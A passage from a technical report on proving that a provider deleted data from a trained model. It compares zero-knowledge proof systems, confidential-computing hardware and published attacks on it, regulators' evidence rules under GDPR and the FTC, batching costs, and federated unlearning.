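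Recursion keeps the user's work small, but the provider's work still grows with every step. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues increased the number of minibatches from 1 to 500 for the small convolutional network, the final proof stayed at about 4 KB and still took about 4 milliseconds to check, but proving time rose from 11 seconds to 88 minutes.

Akgül and colleagues prove the steps separately and then combine the proofs in a tree, a method they call folding. Without folding, 10,000 proofs of 220 KB each would take up 2.2 GB, and checking them at 7.6 milliseconds each would take 76 seconds. Folding reduced them to one 2.6 MB proof that took 0.13 seconds to check. The folding took 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors (GPUs), in addition to the time to make the 10,000 proofs.

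### What researchers have measured

The table below starts with Garg and colleagues' 2023 system for logistic regression. The figures for that system, for Kaizen and for ZkAudit (a 2024 system for auditing training without revealing the data) come from a comparison by Liang and colleagues. The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress.

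| System | Model | Subject of the proof | Prover time | Verifier time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | A training run | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments | 30 s | 350 MB |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues (Kaizen, 2024) | VGG-11, 10.1 million | One training step | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 0.13 s | 1.63 MB |
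| ZkAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million | One training step | 328 s | 0.006 s | 9 KB |
| Akgül and colleagues (2025) | Unnamed language model with small adapters | One adapter update | 16.8 s | 0.008 s | 220 KB |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2026) | ResNet18, 11.2 million | 20 private updates | 5,163 s | 0.005 s | 4 KB |
| Liang and colleagues (2026) | Four language models, 1.1–1.5 billion | Loss on one 512-token text | 41–59 s, plus 138–206 s for commitments | 0.4 s | 17–20 MB |

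Parameter count is a poor guide to proving time when the proof systems differ. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and minibatches of 64, while Kaizen needs almost 15 minutes for a network of about the same size. The abstract of an earlier version of *zkDL*, posted by the cryptography association IACR (2023), gives less than a minute for 200 million parameters. Part of the gap between zkDL and Kaizen may come from the networks. Kaizen's network, VGG-11, is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so it does far more arithmetic per parameter than a fully connected network. Kaizen also has to link its steps by recursion.

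The proving times that Abdolmaleki and colleagues report are probably too low for a complete proof of training. Their protocol requires the provider to prove that it computed the gradients correctly from the committed data. But for their experiments they list only four proofs per minibatch, which cover limiting the size of the gradients, averaging them, adding noise and updating the weights. If the experiments omit the gradient proof, they omit the part that matters most for deletion, because without it a provider could compute gradients from a deleted record and then process them correctly.

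### Proving the result instead of the training

Liang and colleagues avoid proving the training steps. They prove how well the finished model performs on texts that an auditor chooses.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on the model's architecture, the score to compute and the range of acceptable scores.
2. The provider commits to the weights $\theta$.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts $S$.
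4. The provider runs the model on them and proves that the score is $v = L(f_\theta(S))$, where $f_\theta$ is the model and $L$ the scoring function.

Because the provider commits to the weights before it sees the texts, it cannot tune the model to do well on them. Proving time does not depend on the number of training steps, and it grew slowly with the size of the model, from 15.7 seconds for 125 million parameters to 131 seconds for 13 billion. Liang and colleagues calculated these times by timing each kind of operation separately, on synthetic numbers, and adding up the results, rather than by timing a complete proof. They report the commitment time separately, and it grows in proportion to the size of the model, to about half an hour at 13 billion parameters.

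This certificate cannot show that the provider left out a specific record, because the proof does not use the training data. Thudi and colleagues argued that training with and without a record can produce the same parameters. Two providers with identical weights would then get identical certificates, even if only one had trained on the record.

Liang and colleagues suggest a membership inference test with a guarantee that the score comes from the committed model. The auditor uses the record itself as the test text, and a low loss suggests that the model memorised it. Suppose the record is a paragraph that the provider says it deleted. Its average loss is 3.1 per token, and similar paragraphs that the model never saw have losses between 2.8 and 3.4. The provider may have deleted the paragraph, or it may have trained on it without the model memorising much. A low loss would not prove that the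 provider kept the paragraph either, since other people may have quoted it elsewhere in the training data.

The order of the steps gives little protection here, because the provider already knows from the deletion request which record the auditor is likely to test. The provider could train the model to have a high loss on that exact text before committing to the model. Testing reworded versions of the text would make this harder.

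The certificate would be more useful combined with the planted backdoors that Sommer and colleagues tested. Their users had to send queries anonymously, which a proof would make unnecessary. The provider could commit to its model first, the user could then reveal the secret pattern, and the provider would have to prove that its answers came from the committed model. The provider could still try to remove the backdoor before committing.

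A proof about the finished weights is sometimes enough. Bell and colleagues' deletion proof for simple models doesn't cover the training steps, but it covers all the remaining records and relies on a loss with a single lowest point. Language models have no such loss. The certificate from Liang and colleagues doesn't cover the training records, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of where a model came from.

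### An estimate for 10,000 steps

Suppose a provider has to prove a retraining run of 10,000 steps, and each step takes as long as in the published tests.

| System | Time per step | Time for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 882 s | 102 days |
| ZkAudit | 328 s | 38 days |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues, ResNet18 | 258 s | 30 days |
| Akgül and colleagues, larger adapters | 31.2 s | 3.6 days |
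| Akgül and colleagues, smaller adapters | 16.8 s | 47 hours |
| *zkDL* | under 1 s | under 3 hours |

These estimates assume a single machine like the one used in each test, running continuously on steps of the same size. They leave out Kaizen's 218 seconds for commitments. If the provider had to repeat the commitments at every step, Kaizen's total would rise to 127 days. Using more machines would shorten the wait without changing the total amount of computation, since a provider that has saved the intermediate states can prove many steps at once. A hundred machines might finish the 102 days of work in about a day, but Kaizen's recursion links each proof to the one before, so some of the work may have to be done in order.

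Ordinary training of VGG-11 for 10,000 steps would take about 17 minutes on a GPU, assuming a tenth of a second per step, a generous allowance for such a small network. Proving those steps would take almost 9,000 times as long.

The figures from Liang and colleagues give a similar ratio. Running a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 512 tokens takes about 1.3 trillion operations, two per parameter per token. A GPU performing 100 trillion operations per second needs about 0.013 seconds for this, while the proof took 59 seconds, about 4,400 times as long. Training on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it. If proving grows by the same factor, a proof of training this model on 100 billion tokens would take one GPU about 1,100 years, compared with 90 days for the training itself. Proving that a provider retrained a large language model from scratch is therefore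 far from practical with these methods.

The 47-hour estimate for adapters looks much more practical but is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds for a complete step with 2,048-token texts, on a server with up to four GPUs. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, softmax alone took at least 23 seconds for a 512-token text. A text four times as long has 16 times as many pairs of tokens, so softmax would probably take more than six minutes on one GPU, not including any training.

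Akgül and colleagues don't name their language model or give its size, so it may be much smaller. Their formula for circuit size also has no term for the model's frozen weights, which training leaves unchanged. But the gradients for the adapters depend on those weights, and a complete proof has to cover that computation. It would be unwise to plan a billion-parameter service around the 47-hour figure until somebody reproduces the result on a named model.

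### What batching, SISA and adapters would save

Weng and colleagues suggest collecting deletion requests and retraining once, which also reduces the number of proofs. If a hundred people request deletion in the same month, the provider needs one proof instead of a hundred. At Kaizen's speed, the provider would still need at least four machines to finish that proof within a month.

Larger minibatches would also reduce proving time, because the provider would have to prove fewer weight updates for the same number of records. In tests by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, the updates took 56% of the proving time for ResNet18. Doubling the minibatch size might therefore save about a quarter of the time, if proving an update takes equally long at any minibatch size. The larger minibatches would change the training, and possibly the model's accuracy.

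With SISA, if the 10,000 steps are spread evenly over 20 shards, the provider has to prove only 500 steps for one deletion, which takes about 5 days at Kaizen's speed instead of 102. Slicing reduces this further. Each stage of training adds a new slice to all the earlier ones, so later stages take longer. With many slices and an equal number of passes at each stage, a deletion from a random slice requires redoing about two thirds of the shard's training on average, which would take about 3.4 days to prove.

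The savings from batching and SISA overlap. If 20 people ask for deletion and their records are spread at random over 20 shards, the provider can expect to retrain

$$20\left(1-\left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 12.8$$

shards, or 64% of the model. With 100 requests, it would have to retrain almost all of them. The provider also has to prove the original training of every shard, so SISA doesn't reduce the 102 days for the initial proof.

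Adapters reduce the number of weights that change during training. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 8 (two thin matrices whose product adjusts the large one) has 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. The other weights stay frozen, so the provider can commit to them once and reuse the commitment. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model that Liang and colleagues tested, committing to all the weights once took 175 seconds, so doing it at each of 10,000 steps would take about 20 days.

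Using smaller adapters doesn't reduce proving time proportionally, because the proof also covers work that doesn't depend on their size. When Akgül and colleagues halved the adapters' rank from 8 to 4, proving time fell only from 16.8 to 12.2 seconds.

A provider could combine adapters with SISA by training a separate adapter for each shard. With 20 shards and the reported 16.8 seconds per step, proving one deletion would take a little over two hours.

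Akgül and colleagues also sketch a proof of deletion that goes back to an earlier state and replays the affected steps without the record. They did not build or time it. Exact deletion requires replaying every step from the record's first appearance onward. In a single pass over the data in random order, that is half the run on average, or about 23 hours for a 10,000-step run.

Adapters only help with records that the provider used for fine-tuning. The proof starts from a finished base model, so someone whose text was in the base model's training data would get no evidence that the text's influence is gone.

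## How fast and how trustworthy is trusted hardware for modern training?

Proving a training run in zero knowledge can take thousands of times as long as the training. Trusted hardware slows training far less, so it is the more realistic option for large models. But the SGX enclave that Weng and colleagues used for their deletion protocol had only about 94 MB of usable memory and couldn't use a GPU. Newer hardware removes both limits, but researchers have broken it repeatedly since 2025, and a provider that owns the machine would be well placed to carry out several of their attacks.

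### From small enclaves to virtual machines and GPUs

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical server. The provider can run ordinary training programs inside the virtual machine without rewriting them. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

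Recent NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100, H200 and B200, have a confidential mode that extends this protection to the GPU's own memory. The user then needs evidence about the processor, the software and the GPU together. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe a chain of measurements that provides it:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor measures its firmware, and the firmware measures the operating system.
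2. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number through the GPU driver. The GPU returns that number with measurements of its own state, signed with a key that NVIDIA's certificates vouch for.
3. The virtual machine checks the signature, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
4. An attestation service checks the reports on the virtual machine and the GPU. Only then does it release secrets such as the key to the training data.

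The check on the GPU runs inside the virtual machine, so the user can rely on it only because the processor has already measured the software that performs it. The hardware checks took 1.16 seconds on average, although Schambach and colleagues had to skip part of the verification because their processor was a pre-production model.

An administrator of the provider's servers can often open a session inside a running virtual machine and take full control of it. Measurements taken at startup don't reveal this, so Schambach and colleagues also hash the AI program itself and give the secrets only to that program, which adds about 0.015 seconds. To prove a deletion, the program would still have to do the same bookkeeping as the SGX protocol.

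### Where encryption slows the work

Arithmetic inside a confidential GPU runs at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from encrypting everything that enters or leaves the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which tested a server with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so independent replication would be welcome, but they publish the underlying times and ran each comparison on the same machine.

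Data travelling between the processor and the GPU has to pass through an unprotected area of memory called a bounce buffer. The sender encrypts the data and copies it there, and the receiver fetches and decrypts it. Transfers to the GPU ran at 3.5 to 10 GB per second, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. The slowdown matters mostly when the provider loads a model, because the weights stay on the GPU afterwards.

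Each command to the GPU also takes longer with protection, 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, which adds up when a program sends many short commands. In a simulation of a language model producing text, each step needed about 181 commands and took 6.4 milliseconds with protection and 2.6 without. When Asad and Grunseid combined all the commands in a step into one, the difference almost disappeared.

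Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. When several GPUs train one model, they constantly exchange intermediate results, and encryption slowed these exchanges by 11% to 18%. Better software can reduce the number of exchanges, but it can't remove the encryption.

### Measured slowdowns

Most published measurements concern inference, meaning the use of a finished model, and not training.

| Work | GPUs | Effect of confidential mode |
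|---|---|---|
| Inference, Llama 3.1 8B | One H200 | Overhead of 35.0% to 62.8% |
| Inference, Qwen3 8B, standard software | One B200 | 34% to 39% lower throughput |
| Inference, Qwen2.5 72B, modified software | One B200 | Usually about 1% lower throughput or less |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | About 3% lower throughput for long answers, 14% for short ones |
| Training, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 13% more time |
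| Training, 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 24% more time |
| Training, 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | Eight B200s | 11% more time |

The H200 figures come from Schambach and colleagues, who used Intel TDX and varied the number of requests the GPU handled at once from 1 to 64. The overhead was lowest with the largest batches, because the GPU then spent more time computing and less waiting for data. They don't say exactly how they calculated the percentages. The time between words rose by a similar 35.2% at the low end, so the percentages probably measure extra time, in which case a 35% overhead is a 26% drop in throughput. The overhead that the paper describes as negligible is only what its own software adds to confidential mode.

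These results are a poor guide to training, because training on one GPU sends fewer small messages back and forth, and training on many GPUs depends on the links between them. The best available evidence on the larger of these two effects comes from Asad and Grunseid's training measurements. With 16-bit numbers, the 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 seconds without, apparently for one training step. Their headline slowdown of 10% to 13% leaves out the 8-bit result, where the time rose from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds. But even without protection, 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit training on this server, so a provider would have little reason to choose it.

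A 13% slowdown would extend a 90-day training run to about 102 days.

All eight GPUs were in a single server, whereas companies train large language models on many servers. In confidential mode, these GPUs can't exchange data directly with a network card, so data for another server has to go through the slow bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this, and there appear to be no public measurements from 2026 of confidential training across several servers. SISA might avoid much of the problem, since nothing passes between shards during training. A provider could keep each shard on its own server if the submodel fits there.

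### Checking a GPU that has no protection

Many GPUs have no confidential mode at all, including NVIDIA's V100, A100 and RTX 4090. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, combine such a GPU with a protected virtual machine on the CPU. They designed the system to certify differentially private training, with its shortened gradients and added noise. One training step works as follows:

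1. The virtual machine holds the official copy of the model and the random seeds. It tells the GPU which records belong in the minibatch.
2. The GPU computes and shortens the gradients, averages them, and commits to the result.
3. The virtual machine then decides at random, with probability $p$, whether to recompute the step on the CPU.
4. It reveals the seed for the noise, and both sides update their copies of the model.

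The GPU keeps training while the CPU checks the selected steps, and the virtual machine issues a certificate only if all of them pass. Whether to check a step is decided at random after the GPU has committed to that step's result, so the provider can't choose to tamper only with steps that won't be checked.

A single tampered step escapes with probability $1-p$. The decisions are independent, so two tampered steps both escape with probability $(1-p)^2$, and the chance of catching at least one of $M$ tampered steps is

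$$P_{\text{caught}} = 1-(1-p)^M.$$

With $p=0.1$, a provider that tampers with two steps escapes detection 81% of the time, while one that tampers with 50 steps escapes about 0.5% of the time. The table combines these chances with the extra training time that Ge and colleagues measured on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU and a 64-processor virtual machine.

| Share of steps checked | Catches 1 tampered step | Catches 10 | Catches 50 | Extra training time |
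|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 13.0% (image network) |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 30.6% (image network) |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | 4.4–14.9% (small language models) |
| 15% | 15% | 80.3% | 99.97% | 11.7–30.2% (small language models) |

The language models were versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Training them entirely inside the CPU's virtual machine would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU, and training the image network there would have taken 20 times as long. The hybrid is much faster, but the CPU still has to recompute whole minibatches. With the larger RoBERTa model, the CPU fell behind at higher checking rates, so the GPU had to wait. A billion-parameter model would probably need many more processors or a lower checking rate, and nobody has reported a test of this design at that size.

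As with replayed training logs, the comparison must tolerate rounding differences, and a provider could exploit this by making a tiny change at every step. Ge and colleagues' protocol therefore adds up the differences it finds and stops the training if the total passes a limit. For GPT-2 with 10% of steps checked, a provider has at most a 5% chance of passing with hidden changes that total more than 9.5 times the largest gradient the protocol allows. Changes of that size could still have about as much influence as nine or ten completely forged steps.

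Such a system could also check a deletion, but at a higher checking rate. Ge and colleagues tolerate fewer than 50 tampered steps, because tampering on that scale barely improved the models and standard membership tests found no extra leakage. However, their attacks were designed to make the whole model more accurate. A provider that wanted to keep one deleted record would need to tamper only when that record would have appeared, roughly once per epoch, so over ten epochs it would have about a 35% chance of escaping detection at a checking rate of $p=0.1$. Ge and colleagues also calculate that if the tampered steps all targeted one person, that person's privacy loss could in theory increase by a factor of hundreds. To keep thousands of deleted records, the provider would have to tamper far more often and would almost certainly fail a check.

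### Which products have researchers broken?

The hybrid ran on AMD SEV-SNP, and both GPU studies used Intel TDX. Researchers have forged attestations on each of them.

TEE.fail, a physical attack disclosed in October 2025, extracted attestation keys. Some came from "fully updated machines in trusted status", and the attack needed less than $1,000 of equipment, according to the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The researchers also used stolen keys to run AI programs on unprotected hardware while passing NVIDIA's attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Someone who has that secret can probably produce keys for later firmware versions, so an update wouldn't restore trust in the chip.

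An attacker can also forge an attestation without the key. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) replaced the recorded measurement of a TDX virtual machine with that of a legitimate program, so the hardware issued a valid report about software that wasn't running. The parts cost $159. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

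XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a similar forgery on SEV-SNP that requires only software control of the server. In a separate test, the researchers read and changed a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

| Attack | Access needed | Affected server products | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
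| Battering RAM, October 2025 | Physical | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Extracts protected data |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Extracts keys, in some cases for attestation |
| Root secret extraction, May 2026 | Software | AMD EPYC Milan | Extracts the secret behind the attestation key |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Forges attestations on TDX |
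| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | AMD SEV-SNP, tested on one Zen 5 chip | Changes protected memory and forges attestations |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Extracts secrets, including a disk-encryption key |

The forgeries are especially useful to a provider that wants to fake a deletion, because the attacker in DDRop launches the virtual machine whose measurement it falsifies, and a provider already launches its own training machine. TDX has an optional mode with stronger memory protection that stops the attacker from reading other customers' virtual machines, but not from forging the attestation of its own virtual machine.

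With a leaked attestation key, the provider can skip the deletion program, keep the old model, and sign a false statement that the agreed program retrained it without the record. The user would find a genuine signature, an approved program and a certificate from the manufacturer, and no further check on the attestation would reveal the fraud. *VerifiableFL* notes more generally that someone who obtains the attestation key can back up false claims about how a model was trained.

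### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD say their products aren't meant to prevent the physical attacks. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research doesn't change this position. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. It gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to another attack that requires access to the motherboard.

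*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM largely to how current processors encrypt memory. Changing that encryption requires new hardware rather than a software update. The older SGX for consumer processors resisted this kind of attack. Newer designs protect far more memory, which makes room for modern training, but they no longer guarantee that the processor reads the latest value written there. DDRop exploits this weakness, which makes the hardware easier for its owner to attack.

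AMD is releasing fixes for the two attacks from November. It lists firmware for Mior and microcode (low-level processor instructions) for Skyfall, both dated August 12, and planned to send server makers further updates in November and December. The provider still has to install these updates, so users should reject attestations from machines running older firmware or microcode.

The companies are more dismissive of side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques in a study of TDX as known and out of scope. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* calls side-channel attacks "frequently impractical" and says outside researchers have not broken the basic guarantees on Intel's latest platforms. But Intel's announcement about TEE.fail lists its Xeon 6 processors as affected, so the claim seems to hold only if physical attacks are excluded.

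Excluding physical attacks is defensible when the customer of a large cloud company wants protection from other customers or from a hacked hypervisor, because few outsiders can get near a server in a guarded data centre. Battering RAM names rogue employees, technicians, law enforcement and supply-chain tampering as the expected sources of such attacks, according to SecurityWeek. A provider with its own servers has easier access than any of these. In proof of deletion, the provider is also the party the user has most reason to suspect, but the hardware makers' guarantees don't cover physical attacks by the provider.

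### Hosting, inspection and revocation

A provider could rent protected virtual machines from an independent cloud company. It would then control neither the hardware nor the hypervisor, so it couldn't carry out the attacks in the table without the cloud company's help. This is probably the best protection available today, but the user has to know that the training took place on the cloud company's machines. Otherwise, the provider could extract a key from a server in its own office and sign everything with that key.

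An ordinary attestation identifies the software but not where it is running. *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) describes research showing that an attacker can divert a user's connection from a genuine protected server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

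*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to provide evidence that a virtual machine is running in a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation, as well as the chip maker, vouch for the machine. Either could work if the cloud company is independent and keeps its buildings secure, but they don't help much when a company trains models in its own data centres, because the company under suspicion would be vouching for its own machines.

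An auditor could inspect and seal the provider's own servers instead. The auditor would have to watch the machines for the whole training run and every later deletion, because somebody can install the DDRop device in minutes. Even then, the auditor couldn't rule out that someone had altered the hardware before delivery. A sealed server would also remain vulnerable to software attacks such as Mior until the provider installed the fixes.

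The manufacturer can revoke the certificate for a stolen key only after it learns of the leak. Users who check for revocation will then reject the key's signatures. But a provider that extracted the key from its own processor would have no reason to tell anyone. The manufacturer could revoke every key from a vulnerable generation of processors, though that would also invalidate honest providers' keys.

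*VerifiableFL* proposes reducing the damage from leaks with an environment in which software can never access the signing key and the operator may read everything else. This would suit deletion, since the provider already has the training data. A version built on SEV-SNP, with slightly weaker guarantees, reduced training throughput by less than 12%. But the design still relies on the hardware to protect the program from changes and measure it correctly, so an attack like Mior or DDRop could defeat it without exposing the key.

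## What would it take to use these proofs in a running service?

To prove deletions to its users, a company would first need to know what the law requires. It would also have to prepare its data, change how it trains its models, and find someone to check the proofs.

### Does the right to erasure cover trained models?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased, but only in some situations. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, lists six grounds for a request, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful use, and five exceptions, such as freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims (*Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers*, 2026).

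Whether the right extends to a trained model depends on whether the model is anonymous. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The French regulator CNIL's guidance, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), extends people's rights to every model that fails this test. CNIL thinks this generally includes large language models trained on public sources.

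CNIL considers retraining the most effective response if the provider still has the training data. The provider may collect requests and retrain periodically. It has one month to respond, or up to three if the requests are complex or numerous and it tells people about the delay. In the meantime, or if retraining would be disproportionate, it can filter the model's outputs. It can also refuse a request. In one of CNIL's examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model, and the provider may in principle refuse because of the high cost of retraining. In another, an insurance model reveals how much a customer received for a claim, and the provider must in principle find a solution.

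A proof of exact unlearning shows that the provider retrained without a particular record, but CNIL and the EDPB are more interested in whether the model can still reveal someone's data. A filter might satisfy CNIL without any change to the model. A provider could also prove that it removed all of a user's uploads even if its model still repeats facts about that user learned from other people's posts.

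### What do regulators accept as evidence?

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy every model built with its users' biometric data. As evidence, the FTC asked for a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

In a more recent case, the only evidence of deletion was again the company's word. Clarifai, a face recognition company, certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted three million photos from the dating site OkCupid, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the company didn't answer questions about how many models it had deleted. US orders to delete models may become rarer. On the day the FTC settled with OkCupid, Commissioner Mark Meador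 said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

In Europe, companies must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR, and a cryptographic proof could be part of the evidence. But the EDPB, CNIL and the FTC don't appear to require such a proof, or to have said that one would be enough.

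Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, calls membership inference, an ordinary test for deletion, unreliable because a well-developed model resists the attack whether or not the provider deleted anything. The EDPB commissioned the report, which doesn't necessarily reflect its official position.

It would make sense to ask for both a proof and a sworn statement. Unlike a proof, a sworn statement can cover copies on backup disks and old models on other servers, and whoever signs it risks prosecution for lying. But the regulator has to discover the lie first, whereas a false zero-knowledge proof should fail as soon as somebody checks it.

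A provider's best reason to volunteer a proof may be to avoid losing its whole model. Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators can order a company to erase the entire model if it can't erase only the unlawful data, and they may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. A provider that can prove it retrained without the data could better argue for a milder order. But regulators also consider whether an order is technically and financially feasible. If they insisted on a proof that took thousands of times as much computation as retraining, providers would have a stronger argument against having to retrain or prove anything.

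Proofs also wouldn't fix most of the problems regulators currently find with erasure. After 32 authorities collected answers from 764 organisations in 2025, the EDPB listed seven recurring problems, including missing procedures, poorly trained staff and difficulty deleting data from backups.

### Preparing the data

Clarifai's founder asked OkCupid for the photos in 2014. Unless a company committed to its training data at the time, it can't later prove what its models were trained on, because a commitment made today shows only what the company now says it used.

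A provider can still bring an old model into the system by retraining it from scratch, if the model is small enough for that to be practical. But retraining requires the original data, and CNIL doesn't expect providers who can't identify the people in their training data to keep it just to answer requests.

The provider also has to know which record belongs to whom. This is easy for a photo app with user accounts, but under CNIL's guidance, a provider doesn't normally need to identify the people in its training data. For example, if privacy rules require it to blur the faces in a photo collection, it needn't keep the originals so that people can find themselves later. A provider may therefore have good legal reasons to discard the information needed for a proof about one person's record.

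For scraped web pages, CNIL suggests that people could supply the page's address and the provider could keep an index of addresses. The provider could then find the page, remove it and prove the removal. However, one page may mention five people, none of whom wrote it. The deletion protocols are designed for records with one owner each, so somebody would have to decide whether any one of the five can have the whole page removed.

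### Making training repeatable

Eisenhofer and colleagues require the same inputs to produce the same model every time. The agreed seed fixes the random choices, but Shrishak notes that results can also vary when processors work in parallel without synchronised timing.

Parallel processors are a problem because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer rounds to whole numbers and adds 0.4, 0.4 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 0.8 to 1, then adds 1 to get 2. If it adds 1 and 0.4 first, it rounds 1.4 to 1, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 1 again. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but processors that add gradients in whatever order they arrive can still produce slightly different models.

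For a zero-knowledge proof, the provider must train in a fixed order with the circuit's own arithmetic. It must then deploy that exact model, because the proof doesn't cover a similar one trained the usual way. This requirement doesn't apply to trusted hardware, because the enclave signs the model it produced and nobody has to reproduce it.

### Who checks the later updates?

A provider that updates its model every night would issue 365 proofs a year. Few people who have left a service will check them all, so they need an auditor. The auditor would have to:

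1. review the agreed training and deletion programs, and review them again whenever they change;
2. keep every commitment the provider publishes, and make sure that users see the same ones;
3. check each proof against the previous commitment;
4. test whether the live service answers from the latest model;
5. report any failure to users and the regulator.

Software can do most of this after the initial review. But the work is continuous, and regulators aren't set up for it. In the EDPB's 2025 exercise, the authorities that opened formal investigations audited only three to nine organisations each. A private auditor could do the checking, but someone would have to pay for it, and users would have to trust that the auditor is independent.

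In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) propose building zero-knowledge proofs into the normal process of developing and running AI models, so that auditors can check compliance without seeing the model or its data. They compared several proof systems on models of increasing complexity and found the approach workable where the provider can generate proofs in the background. Their detailed example is a financial risk audit, but background proving would also suit deletion, since the provider has at least a month.

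### One deletion or a thousand

Batching saves proving work, but people have to wait for the batch to fill up. Suppose a service gets 1,000 deletion requests in 30 days, evenly spread, and that retraining the model and proving it takes one machine two days. The two days are an assumption, since proving times vary so much between models. If $n$ requests share one retraining, $\lambda$ is the number of requests per day, and $P$ is the time for one retraining and proof, then

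$$\text{machine time per request} = \frac{P}{n}, \qquad \text{longest wait} \approx \frac{n}{\lambda} + P.$$

| Requests per retraining | Machine time per request | Average wait | Longest wait | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 hours | 2 days | 2 days | 67 |
| 100 | 29 minutes | 3.5 days | 5 days | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 minutes | 17 days | 32 days | 1 |

The batch of 1,000 uses the least computation, but the first person in it waits slightly longer than the GDPR's normal limit of a month. The provider could stop collecting after four weeks, or tell people that it needs an extension. A batch of 100 seems better. It keeps one machine busy for 20 days a month, and nobody waits more than five days. One machine could keep up with batches as small as 67.

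Batching doesn't help if a single proof takes too long. At Kaizen's speed, one machine proving a run of 10,000 steps would miss even the extended three-month limit.

With SISA, the provider can also reduce retraining by putting the data that people are most likely to want deleted into the same shard, as Shrishak suggests. If that shard held a twentieth of the data and attracted nearly all the requests, each batch of deletions would take about a twentieth of the work of retraining every shard. But some people are more likely than others to request deletion, so the model's accuracy may fall more for some groups than for others. Shrishak recommends checking accuracy for each group after unlearning, which a proof of deletion doesn't do.

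### When many organisations train one model

In federated learning, a provider alone can't prove a deletion, because it has never seen the participants' data. The other participants also have to show that they computed their new updates correctly.

*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* proposes VERIFUL, a framework for proving that data was removed from a jointly trained model. In its example, several hospitals have trained a cancer model together, and one has to remove some patients' records. The hospitals agree on who will do the unlearning and which method to use. Whoever does the unlearning then produces commitments to their data and updates, along with proofs that they followed the method. Finally, the group chooses who will check the evidence, which could be the hospital that made the request, the other hospitals, the central server or an outside auditor.

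VERIFUL has five goals:

- completeness, meaning that the data's influence is gone;
- timeliness;
- correctness, meaning that everyone followed the agreed procedure;
- exclusivity, meaning that other participants' contributions are intact;
- reversibility, meaning that the participant who made the request can change its mind.

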